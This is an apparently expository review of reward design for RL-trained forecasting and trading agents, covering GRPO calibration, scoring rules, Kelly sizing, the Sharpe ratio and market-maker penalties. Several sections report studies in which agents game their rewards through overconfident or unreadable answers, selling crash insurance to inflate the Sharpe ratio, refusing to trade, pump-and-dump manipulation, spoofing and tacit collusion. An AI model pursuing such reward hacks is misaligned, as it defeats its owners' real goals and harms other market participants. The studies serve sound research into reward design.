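The reward in both experiments was the logarithmic score. Besides GRPO with and without the division, Bereket and Leskovec tried RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group, and PPO, which trains a second network to supply the baseline. To measure calibration, they sorted the forecasts into ten bins and averaged the gap between each bin's mean forecast and its observed frequency. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%.

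| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Accuracy, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, standard GRPO settled on 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and on 99% for every category above it. When true probabilities are spread evenly, those above 50% average 75%, so a forecast of 99% is too high by 24 percentage points on average, which explains the size of the error. Accuracy hardly changed because the forecasts stayed on the correct side of 50%, so a designer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the fault.

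The extreme forecasts also lost information. Bereket and Leskovec measured how often a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. In the simulation, standard GRPO scored 0.75 and the other methods scored 0.82, because standard GRPO no longer distinguished events with a 60% chance of happening from those with a 95% chance. On the gene task, it scored 0.69 compared with 0.72.

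The gene comparison puts standard GRPO at some disadvantage. For the other three methods, the researchers chose the version of the model with the best validation reward, which came late in training. For standard GRPO, they used a version from the same late stage, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. They wanted to see where it would end up, and stopping early would have hidden part of the problem. They also selected the data so that half the tests showed a strong effect, but strong effects are much rarer in practice. Even the well-calibrated models would therefore need adjusting before a laboratory could rely on their probabilities.

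### An agent that finds its own evidence

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the division on forecasts of world events. Their agent, AlphaBet, is a 106-billion-parameter language model that searches and reads news articles, runs calculations and then reports a probability for each possible outcome. The training questions covered 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. The agent forecast each event on several dates before the result was known, which made 3,965 forecasting tasks.

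A single outcome can be used to properly score all the forecasts of an event. The honest probability may be 40% in March and 80% in May, and reporting it maximizes the expected score on each date. However, all the forecasts of an event depend on the same outcome, so 3,965 tasks provide less independent evidence than 3,965 events would.

The reward was the negative Brier score, plus penalties for badly formatted answers and calls to nonexistent tools. For questions with several options, the Brier score sums the squared errors across all options and ranges from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Ye and colleagues evaluated the agent on later events from two benchmarks, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX.

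| Forecaster | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| Model before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. On Forecast-Dojo, it improved the score by 0.072 for events more than two weeks away, but by only 0.017 for those within three days. The agent still forecast worse than the betting crowd, which gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability on a geometric average.

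To see why the agent had improved, Ye and colleagues split its avoidable error into two parts. Let $q$ be the probability that all the published evidence supports, $q^H$ the probability that the articles the agent found support, and $p$ its report. For a yes-or-no question, the expected loss above the best achievable is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-q^H)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(q^H-p)^2\big].$$

The first term is the penalty for missing information, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. Suppose the full evidence supports a forecast of 80% for half of the questions and 40% for the rest, but the agent finds only articles that look the same in both cases. Those articles support 60%. If the agent reports 90%, the penalty is 0.04 for missing information and 0.09 for misreporting.

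Nobody can observe these probabilities for real events, so the researchers measured the two kinds of improvement by swapping articles between models. They saved the articles the agent found before and after training, and asked models to forecast from them without searching further.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
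| Before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| After training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Given the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. The articles found after training improved the score by about 0.015 when the forecasting model was held fixed. Two models from other companies also forecast slightly better from those articles, so the agent had not merely learned to find articles that suited its own way of forecasting. Most of the gain came from better reporting of probabilities, and more than half of that gain remained when the models had no articles.

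Ye and colleagues then trained the model with and without GRPO's division, under both the Brier and the logarithmic reward. These are the Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo after 39 training steps, with the number of unusable answers out of 3,188 in brackets.

| Reward in training | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 (121) | 0.673 (3) |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 (10) | 0.687 (13) |

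Unusable answers get the worst possible score of 2. They account for about half of the difference in the first row and none of it in the second. Among forecasts that were usable in both versions, the models trained without the division still scored significantly better, though accuracy did not differ significantly. As in the gene experiment, the division mostly damaged calibration, and the forecasts were too extreme.

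### Resolved events or market prices

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, and each result is partly luck. A designer could instead reward the agent for matching a prediction market, with a reward of $-(p-m)^2$, where $m$ is the current price expressed as a probability. This reward is available immediately and doesn't depend on how the event turns out. But the agent now does best by reporting $m$ instead of $q$, so it learns to match the market even when the market is wrong.

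The choice between outcomes and market prices is therefore a choice between noise and bias. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the market price is 65%. The squared difference between the outcome and the true probability averages 0.21, while the squared error of the price is only 0.0025. For a single question, the price is much more accurate. Over many similar questions the noise in the outcomes averages out, and after 84 of them the average outcome is as accurate as the price. Beyond that, the average outcome is more accurate, provided the prices are all wrong by the same amount in the same direction. If they are too low on some questions and too high on others, their errors average out as well.

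Market prices would often be good training targets. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin et al., 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved Polymarket questions, with the negative Brier score as the reward. On 1,265 later questions, the best version had an average loss of 0.190, against 0.151 for the market price at the same time. Still, the model's forecasts contained some information that the prices did not. In simulated bets against the market on questions priced between 40% and 60%, the model won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. A model trained to match prices would not be rewarded for disagreeing with them. The paper used prices only as a benchmark and did not train a second model to match them, so its results do not show whether outcomes or prices make the better reward.

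An agent rewarded for outcomes may still learn to copy the market. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates new questions every day, lets agents search the web and forecast, and rewards them once the results are known the next day. The agents can look up the odds on betting sites, which the paper lists as a limitation. Repeating the odds is not dishonest, since they may be the best available evidence, but an agent that has learned only to look up prices will do badly on questions that have no market. Xu and colleagues use market forecasts more safely, as one reference for comparison.

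Outcomes can also be biased if some are more likely to go missing than others. Han and colleagues discarded the 36% of their questions for which they could not retrieve a result at the scheduled time. This does no harm if yes and no results go missing equally often, but otherwise it skews the rewards. Suppose each event has a 30% chance of happening, and the system retrieves 90% of the yes results in time but only 50% of the no results. Among the remaining questions, 44% have the answer yes, so the Brier score rewards a forecast of 44% instead of 30%. Turtel and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by testing only on questions whose original closing date had passed.

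### Unreadable answers and leaked results

Language models sometimes fail to give a readable probability, and the designer has to decide how to score the failure. Scoring it as a forecast of 50%, with a Brier loss of 0.25, lets an overconfident model raise its reward by giving an unreadable answer instead of correcting its forecast. For example, if the model forecasts 90% when the true probability is 60%, its expected loss is 0.33. A model that forecasts the true probability $q$ can't gain this way, because its expected loss, $q(1-q)$, is never above 0.25.

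Turtel and colleagues gave unreadable answers a loss of 0.25 in evaluation but the maximum loss of 1 in training. The other three teams that trained forecasters also gave them the worst possible score. A model then can't gain by giving an unreadable answer, because no readable forecast can score worse. A lenient score in evaluation can still overstate the accuracy of a model that fails to answer the questions it would have got badly wrong.

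Leaked results are harder to detect. If an article in the agent's search results already reports the outcome, the agent should forecast a probability of 0 or 1, and the reward trains it to look for such articles and trust them completely. This habit is useless for real forecasts because no such articles exist yet. Xu and colleagues distinguish leaks through the evidence from leaks through a model's original training data, which may already contain the result.

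Turtel and colleagues used another model to flag test questions whose articles contained information from the future, and removed those questions. They also trained on each question only once and in chronological order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. Ye and colleagues used only events that happened after the release of the model they were training, and let the agent search a stored archive only up to the forecast date. Han and colleagues avoid both kinds of leak by collecting every forecast before the result exists. However, their system forecasts only events due the next day, while the other two can use questions that took months to resolve.

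Forecasts can also drift to the extremes, as expected from GRPO's formula. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, standard GRPO placed 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share was 7.9%, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such text and for missing explanations, and in a larger training run with these penalties the share was 13.1%. A high share can be justified because some events are nearly certain, so the designer has to check whether events forecast at 95% happen about 95% of the time.

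A model can also earn a fairly high reward without analysing the questions. Lee and colleagues call this the simple reward structure problem. If only 20% of the questions in a dataset have the answer yes, a model that always says 20% has an average loss of 0.16, well below the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Designers should therefore compare a forecaster with one that always gives the dataset's base rate, as well as with one that always says 50%.

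### Contests that pay only the winner

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster is trying to maximize its expected score. In a contest with a single prize, the forecaster instead tries to maximize its chance of coming first. Suppose that ten forecasters each predict the same 20 independent events, each of which has a 70% chance of happening. The lowest total Brier loss wins, and ties split the prize. If all ten honestly say 70%, they tie and each gets a tenth of the prize. If one of them says 80% every time, its expected loss rises from 0.21 to 0.22 per question, but it wins outright whenever at least 16 of the events happen. Its average share of the prize rises to about a quarter.

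Longer contests reduce the temptation to exaggerate, but only slowly. With 100 questions, the same exaggeration still earns about 12% of the prize. Exaggeration doesn't always help, though. In the 20-question contest, if all nine rivals say 80%, a forecaster who says 70% gets about 60% of the prize. The best report depends on what the others are likely to say, so the forecasts no longer show what anyone believes.

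A fixed prize can still reward honesty if everyone gets a share. Let $s_i$ be forecaster $i$'s average reward, which lies between −1 and 0, and let $\bar s_{-i}$ be the average for the other forecasters. With $n$ contestants, forecaster $i$ receives the fraction

$$\frac{1+s_i-\bar s_{-i}}{n}$$

of the prize. The fractions add up to 1, and because a forecaster's report does not affect its rivals' scores, it maximises its expected share by being honest. However, the incentive is weak. With ten contestants, saying 80% instead of 70% every time costs a forecaster only a thousandth of the prize, so the organiser needs a large prize to make careful work worthwhile.

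## Rewards for trading agents

A forecaster only reports a probability, but a trading agent also decides how much money to risk. Designers usually reward the agent with some version of its profit, and different versions can make very different stakes optimal, even when they are computed from the same trades.

### Profit and log wealth

Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet any share of its wealth at even money and wins 55% of the time. Each dollar staked earns 10 cents on average, so an agent rewarded for expected profit should stake everything on every bet. It then has money left after ten bets only if it wins all ten, which has a probability of $0.55^{10}$, or 0.25%. If it does, it has 1,024 times its starting wealth, enough to make the strategy's average result the highest possible.

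Log wealth is the usual alternative. If $W_t$ is the agent's wealth after bet $t$, the reward for the next bet is

$$r_{t+1}=\log\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}.$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth divided by starting wealth. An agent that stakes a fraction $f$ of its wealth has an expected reward per bet of

$$0.55\log(1+f)+0.45\log(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f=0.55-0.45=0.10$. John Kelly published this rule for sizing bets in 1956. The table shows the results of 100 bets for an agent that starts with $100.

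| Share staked | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $270 | $165 |
| 20% | $724 | $99 |
| 50% | $13,150 | 1 cent |
| 100% | $1.38 million | $0 |

The average rises with the stake because a few very lucky runs dominate it. Raw profit is a reasonable reward when each position is tiny compared with the owner's wealth, since $\log(1+x)$ is then nearly $x$. It becomes dangerous when the agent controls the size of its positions and can risk much of the money.

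But log wealth makes the agent cautious only if the agent learns from realistic odds. If the bet won 55% of the time in the training history but really wins 52% of the time, the agent still stakes 10% when it should stake 4%, and its wealth shrinks by about 0.1% per bet in the long run.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so programmers often put a floor under the reward. Suppose the floor is −1 and the bet wins 70% of the time. Without the floor, the agent should stake 40% of its money, for an expected reward of 0.08. With the floor, staking everything has an expected reward of 0.19, so the agent again risks ruin.

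Both rewards are noisy. If a strategy earns 0.05% a day on average, with a daily standard deviation of 2%, it takes 6,400 trading days of results, or about 25 years, before the average return is twice its standard error.

### The Sharpe ratio as a reward

Many investors judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the mean excess portfolio return divided by its standard deviation. The ratio describes a whole period, so it doesn't break down into daily rewards the way profit does. John Moody and colleagues proposed a daily approximation in 1998, the differential Sharpe ratio, and Moody and Matthew Saffell used it in a well-known 2001 paper on learning to trade. Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, define it with two running averages, $A$ for the portfolio return $R$ and $B$ for its square:

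$$D_t=\frac{B_{t-1}(R_t-A_{t-1})-\tfrac12A_{t-1}(R_t^2-B_{t-1})}{(B_{t-1}-A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}}.$$

The reward measures how much the Sharpe ratio would change if the latest portfolio return got slightly more weight in the averages. A higher return increases the reward by raising the mean, but a return far from the mean also raises the standard deviation, which reduces the reward. The formula therefore penalises gains once they are large enough. If the portfolio has been earning 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 1%, the rewards are as follows:

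| Today's portfolio return | Reward |
|---|---|
| −10% | −15.15 |
| −1% | −1.11 |
| +1% | +0.91 |
| +10% | +5.05 |
| +20% | +0.15 |

A gain of 20% receives a lower reward than a gain of 1%. The exact Sharpe ratio behaves the same way, so the approximation isn't at fault. After portfolio returns of 1% and 3%, the ratio is 2. A further return of 2% raises it to 2.45, while a return of 8%, which most owners would welcome, lowers it to 1.36.

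*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele et al., 2024) shows how to use the exact Sharpe ratio. The daily reward is the change in the ratio since the day before, so the rewards add up to the final ratio. The agent's state also includes the average portfolio return so far, the average squared return and the number of days elapsed, because the best action on a given day depends on earlier returns.

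Nägele and colleagues tested both rewards in the trading environment that Sood and colleagues describe, where an agent divides its money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500. They trained five agents on five years of data, chose the one that did best on the following year, and tested it on the year after that. They repeated this for ten overlapping periods between 2006 and 2021.

| Period | Differential Sharpe reward | Exact Sharpe reward |
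|---|---|---|
| Training | 10.51 | 13.33 |
| Evaluation | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Test | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The exact reward was clearly better in training, but the results did not differ significantly in the evaluation and test years. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and the fall from 13.33 to 0.51 supports that explanation. When an agent can memorise its training years this well, a more exact reward mainly helps it memorise them better. Sood and colleagues' environment also has no transaction costs.

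In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for the exact ratio. They leave the state and the rewards unchanged but alter how the learning algorithm combines the rewards. The algorithm tracks the number, mean and variance of the rewards and computes the Sharpe ratio from them. Their agents had an average test ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method and 0.29 for the differential version. But each average comes from only five training runs, and the standard deviations between runs were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22. The lead over Nägele and colleagues' method is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

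### Raising the ratio by selling insurance

The Sharpe ratio itself can reward the wrong trades, and a better optimiser does not fix this. Suppose a portfolio earns 0.5% a month above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 4%, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.43. The agent then starts selling insurance against a market crash. Each month it collects a premium of 0.5% of the portfolio and has a 1% chance of paying out 60% of the portfolio, so the insurance loses 0.1% a month on average.

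There is a 55% chance that five years pass without a payout. In that case, the premiums look like extra profit and the measured Sharpe ratio doubles to 0.87, although the true ratio has fallen to 0.19. An agent trained on those five years would learn to sell as much of this insurance as possible, and a test on another year without a payout would not reveal the mistake.

The Sharpe ratio would still be an unsafe reward even with enough data to expose this particular trade. In 2007, William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch showed that a manager with no forecasting skill can raise the ratio by trading options. The manager sells the chance of large gains and accepts rare large losses in return for steady premiums. This raises the ratio even when the options are fairly priced and the probabilities are known, because large gains increase the standard deviation, which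 is also a poor measure of how bad the worst losses are.

They also showed that a manager can improve the ratio by taking less risk after good results and more after bad ones. An agent that maximises the exact ratio and can see its past results could learn to do this. An objective that directly measures the worst outcomes, such as CVaR, makes the insurance trade less attractive, provided the training data contain some crashes.

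### Profit with an inventory penalty

A market maker offers to buy at one price, the bid, and to sell at a slightly higher price, the ask. If both orders trade, it earns the difference, called the spread. If only one trades, it is left with an inventory that can gain or lose value. Traders with better information tend to trade with the market maker just before the price moves against it, which is called adverse selection.

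Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, trained market makers on Polymarket contracts that pay 1 or 0 depending on whether Bitcoin rises over five minutes. The basic reward is

$$r_t=\text{spread earned on new trades}+q_{t-1}(m_t-m_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the inventory and $m$ is the midpoint between the best bid and ask in the market. Over an episode the rewards add up to the change in the value of the agent's cash and inventory, so they measure the right quantity. But a well-placed order may earn one tick, the smallest price step, while an inventory of four units gains or loses 12 ticks when the midpoint moves by three. Most of the reward then comes from price noise, and the effect of a good or bad quote may show up only many steps later.

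Designers often discourage large inventories by subtracting a penalty $\nu q_t^2$ at every step. Suppose $\nu=0.2$ and the agent earns 2 ticks by buying one unit and selling it 15 steps later. The penalty adds up to 3 ticks, so the total reward is −1 for the trade and 0 for doing nothing. The agent learns to stop trading even though the trade makes money.

A softer version, which counts losses on inventory in full but only part of the gains, has the same tendency. If gains count for half, an inventory equally likely to gain or lose 4 ticks has an average reward of −1 tick instead of 0.

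Lejmi cites a 2025 study of a trading simulator called JaxMARL-HFT, in which market makers with an inventory penalty chose not to trade on 61% to 98% of steps. In Lejmi's own preliminary experiments, removing the "no trade" action did not make the agent trade, because it instead placed orders so far from the market price that nobody accepted them. Rewarding trading volume didn't work either.

Tang and colleagues found similar behaviour outside finance. In a simulated moon landing, they rewarded an agent for its total score minus the variance of its rewards. Landing earns a large reward and crashing a large penalty, and both increase the variance, so the agent avoided them by staying in the air until the episode ended.

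### Splitting the market maker's reward

Lejmi's redesign limits inventory with rules instead of relying only on the reward. The agent may hold at most four units, and in some versions it may not open new positions after losing a certain amount in an episode. Lejmi also divides the work between a quoter, which places the orders, and a risk manager, which closes positions. The quoter earns the spread. The risk manager earns the gains and losses on inventory, minus the cost of closing positions.

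This split has an obvious weakness, because the quoter earns the spread even when the price is about to move against the position. Lejmi tried two remedies. One blends the rewards: the quoter receives

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{spread}+\lambda\cdot\tfrac12\,\text{total profit},$$

and the risk manager's reward changes in the same way. With $\lambda=0.3$, the quoter bears some of the cost of bad positions. The other remedy, called a markout, adds or subtracts a share of the price move over the five steps after each trade. If the quoter buys and the price then falls, its reward falls too.

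Lejmi trained each version on four days of recorded orders and tested it on a day two weeks after the last training day. The final version combines the blend with a markout that grows during training and a loss limit that tightens.

| Version | Average result per episode (ticks) | Steps with no trade chosen | Average inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| JaxMARL-HFT baseline | −46.1 | 19.2% | 1.11 |
| Redesigned single agent | −9.6 | 4.4% | 0.37 |
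| Split | −72.3 | 1.6% | 0.24 |
| Split with blend | −41.0 | 4.7% | 0.17 |
| Split with markout | −5.9 | 20.4% | 0.08 |
| Split with both, plus the loss limit | −4.3 | 19.7% | 0.06 |

The split alone did worse than the baseline, but adding the markout removed most of the loss. In a separate test of the final policies on 48 episodes, the policy trained with the split alone lost money in 45, and the one trained with the markout lost money in 6. This is good evidence that the quoter's reward has to include what happens after the trade.

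The results give less evidence about the inventory penalty. The redesigned single agent kept the baseline's reward, so its improvement must come from its other changes, which include more market data, more ways to place orders and tighter limits. The two best versions also traded less. The markout version traded about 8 units per episode, compared with 28 for the plain split. If those volumes also held on the test day, the loss per unit traded fell from about 2.6 ticks to 0.7, which would mean the agents also chose better trades.

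An agent that never traded would have scored zero, better than every average in the table, so not trading was the right decision if only profit mattered. An owner who wants the agent to keep offering prices, perhaps because an exchange requires it, should include the value of those offers in the reward. Lejmi trained each version only once and charged no fees, and the traders in the recorded data could not react to the agents' orders.

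### FinSMART and the two-condition reward

A designer can also simplify the market's response before using it as a reward. *FinSMART* (Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to label news articles as positive, negative or neutral for a company's shares. A "positive" label is correct if the shares rise and beat the S&P 500 by more than 0.5 percentage points. A "negative" label is correct if the shares fall and trail the index by more than 0.5 points. Otherwise, the correct label is "neutral".

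| Model's label | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct direction | +2 |
| Correctly neutral | +0.1 |
| Opposite direction | −1.5 |
| Missed a clear move, or predicted one that did not happen | −1 |

Comparing the share with the index removes much of the market-wide luck. If everything rises by 2%, the model gets no credit for being positive about one company. Also requiring the share itself to rise or fall as predicted means that a trade in that direction would have made money before costs.

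However, the reward ignores the size of the move, a common problem with thresholds. Suppose the market is flat and, after a certain kind of article, a share rises 0.6% in 60% of cases and falls 5% in the other 40%. The "positive" label has an average reward of 0.6 and the "negative" label −0.1, even though buying the share loses 1.64% on average.

Iacovides and colleagues chose unequal rewards so that the model would not label everything neutral, but these rewards can favour a blind guess. If an article contains no useful information, and the price clearly rises 30% of the time, clearly falls 30% of the time and otherwise makes no clear move, guessing "positive" has an average reward of −0.25, while "neutral" has −0.56.

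GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel this effect, as it does with probability forecasts. If a group of answers contains only "positive" and "neutral" labels, a correct prediction of a rise gets the same weight as a mistaken one. Training then makes "positive" more likely only when the chance of a clear rise is above 50%. This follows from the formula, but the paper does not test it.

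During training, the reward uses the share's movement on the day the article is published. Iacovides and colleagues chose this because the news is much more closely related to that day's prices than to the next day's. For articles from The Motley Fool, the untrained model's label had a correlation of 0.41 with the share's performance against the index on the same day and 0.03 on the next.

The same-day correlation may exist partly because journalists write about price moves that have already happened. An article that says a share fell by 8% this morning makes the correct label easy to guess, but it gives a trader no chance to profit from the fall. The same-day reward is therefore a proxy for the ability to predict later prices. It does not leak future prices into the test, because the researchers trained on articles up to 2018, tested on articles from January 2019 to June 2021, and had the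 agent trade only at the next day's opening prices.

The simulated portfolio bought the 35% of companies with the most positive news each day and bet against the 35% with the most negative. Its daily gains added up to 265%, compared with 110% for FinDPO, an earlier system that used the same base model but learned from human labels. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.97, compared with 1.12 for FinDPO. Retraining every six months raised the total gain to 406%.

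These large improvements come from a backtest, a simulation of trades at past prices, and the paper mentions no trading costs. A gain of 265% over about 630 trading days averages 0.42% a day, and replacing every position each morning means trading four times the portfolio's value. A cost of 0.05% per trade would remove about half the gain, and a cost of 0.1% would remove nearly all. The paper's abstract also gives the improvement over the best earlier method as 220%, while its results show 141%. Another system, Trade-R1, rewards the reasoning behind a trade as well as the market's response.

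### Making money by moving the price

A reward for profit is the same whether the agent made the profit by predicting a price or by moving it. In a pump-and-dump scheme, a trader buys repeatedly to push up the price, then sells at the higher level. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent could learn to do this in a simulated market.

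In their model, trading $v$ units moves the price permanently by

$$0.0001\cdot\operatorname{sign}(v)\,|v|^{0.1}.$$

Because of the small exponent, many small purchases move the price much more than one large sale. Trading also has a temporary cost that rises with the size of each order. The agent has 21 steps and must end with no shares.

Suppose the agent buys 0.07 units at each of the first 20 steps and sells everything at the last step. By the model's formulas, it buys at an average of about 0.00075 above the starting price and sells at about 0.00111 above it. Its expected profit is about 0.0005, although it knows nothing about the company.

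The researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent for 500 episodes without giving it a model of how trades affect prices. They compared it with a conventional program that had the form of the price model built in but had to estimate the model's parameters from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The table gives average profits, in ten-thousandths, over 1,000 test episodes at three levels of price volatility.

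| Method | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 500 episodes | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Estimated model, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Estimated model, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Simple pump-and-dump, true parameters known | 13 | 14 | 32 |

The learning agent made a statistically significant profit at the two lower volatilities. With only 500 orders, the conventional program estimated the parameters badly and lost heavily. At the highest volatility, which the researchers based on Microsoft shares, no method made a significant profit, even with the true parameters. Manipulation was still profitable on average in the model, but the gain was too small relative to price noise to be significant.

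The training reward weakens the claim that the agent discovered manipulation by seeking profit. For a trade of $v$ units at price $S$, it was

$$r=Sv-0.0003\,v^2.$$

Buying shares costs money, but this reward rises when the agent buys. Summed over a complete round trip, the reward would subtract trading gains instead of adding them. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that the agent's preference for buying follows from the form of the reward, and that changing the sign of the first term makes the agent sell instead. In this market, building up a position in either direction and then closing it can be profitable, so the agent could learn to manipulate the market without being rewarded for the profit. The experiment shows that a learning agent can find a manipulative strategy without a model of the market, but it doesn't show that a correct profit reward would lead to one.

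### Spoofing and tacit collusion

A trader can also move a price by spoofing, which means placing large orders that it plans to cancel so that others see false signs of demand or supply. David Byrd studied this in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), using a simulated market with many trading agents. He first added a hand-written spoofing agent and trained a program to recognise its pattern of orders. He then replaced the spoofing agent with a simple agent that maximised profit, and this agent learned on its own to spoof, which was the most profitable strategy.

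Byrd next used the recogniser to change the agent's reward and its choice of actions when its behaviour looked like spoofing. The agent stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one. This approach is useful when nobody can define the forbidden behaviour exactly but examples are available. However, the agent may learn a form of spoofing that the recogniser misses. The whole study took place in simulation, so it does not show how often real trading agents learn to spoof.

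Agents can also profit by competing less. Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1 for both. If they buy $x_1$ and $x_2$ units, the first trader's profit is

$$x_1(10-x_1-x_2).$$

If each trader maximizes its own profit given what the other buys, each buys 3.33 units and earns $11.11. If both hold back and buy 2.5 units each, they earn $12.50 each. The price then rises by $5 instead of $6.67, so it reveals less of what the traders know. But either trader could earn $14.06 by buying 3.75 units while the other still buys 2.5, so holding back normally requires some kind of agreement.

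In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated informed traders that used Q-learning and did not communicate. The traders earned more than they would have under competition, and prices became less informative.

The researchers identified two causes. When random trading by others is limited, the agents can learn to hold back as long as the price suggests that their rivals are holding back too, and to trade aggressively when it suggests otherwise. When random trading is heavy, aggressive strategies sometimes lose a lot through bad luck, so the agents abandon them and rarely try them again, as in the hot stove effect. Because all the agents learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, which raises all their profits.

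An agent trained and tested alone may look harmless, because the collusion appears only when several such agents trade together. These results come only from simulation. Real markets have more participants, and a newcomer using a different method could take the profits that the cautious agents leave behind.

### False drift in simulated prices

An agent can also exploit errors in the simulator. Deep hedging trains a neural network to reduce the risk of an option or similar contract by trading related assets. The network trains on thousands of simulated price paths rather than a single price history. But if prices in the simulator rise on average, the network can improve its result by holding extra shares, which adds a bet on rising prices to the hedge.

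Such a drift is hard to estimate. If a share's annual market return has a standard deviation of 20%, ten years of data give its average with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a share with no real upward trend could easily appear to rise by 6% a year. Simulating more price paths doesn't help, because every path has the same false trend.

In 2021, Hans Buehler, Phillip Murray, Mikko Pakkanen and Ben Wood proposed removing the drift before training. Their method changes the weights of the simulated paths so that no trading strategy makes money on average, while keeping the new weights as close as possible to the old ones. For example, if an asset's price rises by $10 on 60% of paths and falls by $10 on the rest, buying the asset earns $2 on average. Giving the two groups of paths equal weight removes this profit but keeps the same possible moves. When trading has costs, the method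 only has to make the remaining drift too small to cover them.

Buehler and colleagues applied the method to two market simulators and reported hedges that were less sensitive to errors in the estimated price model. This evidence also comes from simulation. The method suits hedging because the owner does not want the agent to bet on price trends. An agent meant to find such trends would have nothing left to learn from the reweighted paths, so its designer has to test the apparent profits on new data instead.

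## Removing luck from the reward

Most of a trading agent's daily profit can come from market-wide moves that it neither caused nor predicted, and its designer can subtract those moves from the reward. Suppose an agent always owns one share and chooses which one. Its choices earn 0.1% a day more than the market. The market's own moves average zero with a standard deviation of 1%, and moves specific to the chosen share have a standard deviation of 0.5%. The two kinds of noise together have a standard deviation of 1.12%, so the agent's edge reaches twice its standard error after

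$$\left(\frac{2\times1.12}{0.1}\right)^2\approx500\text{ days.}$$

Once the designer subtracts the market's move, only the 0.5% remains and 100 days are enough. The subtraction doesn't change which share is best, because the market moves by the same amount whichever share the agent owns.

### Why a baseline does no harm

Let $z$ stand for chance events such as the market's move, and let $b(s,z)$ be a baseline that depends on them. Subtracting it from the return removes $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s,z)$ from the policy-gradient update. If $z$ is independent of the action, given the state, the average of this term is

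$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[b(s,z)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[b(s,z)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big]=0.$$

The first step holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of the probability. The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their sum has zero gradient. The proof works even if the baseline is inaccurate or $z$ includes events that happened after the decision. The training program uses those events, but the agent decides without them.

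The proof fails if the action influences $z$. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients with good blood pressure from 40% to 60%. Without the drug, 90% of patients with good blood pressure survive, compared with 60% of the others. A side effect of the drug lowers survival by 2 percentage points in both groups. In total, 76% of treated patients survive and 72% of untreated ones, so the drug is worth giving. If the designer subtracts the untreated survival rate for each patient's blood pressure after the decision, treated patients score −2 points on average and untreated patients 0. The agent then learns to withhold the drug, because the baseline has removed the benefit of better blood pressure along with the luck.

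A designer can also subtract a correction that depends on the action, as long as it averages zero for every action in every state, so that each action's expected reward stays the same. Unlike a baseline, this correction requires the designer to know the probabilities of the chance events in order to check that it averages zero.

Noise reduction may matter most late in training. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied updates without a baseline and calculated the ratio of the update's variance to the squared size of the true gradient. In their examples, this ratio typically rose as the policy approached the best one, and sometimes grew without limit. In their one-step case, an ordinary baseline would remove the fastest-growing term, because that term comes from the part of the return that the starting state determines.

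### Benchmarks and groups that share a shock

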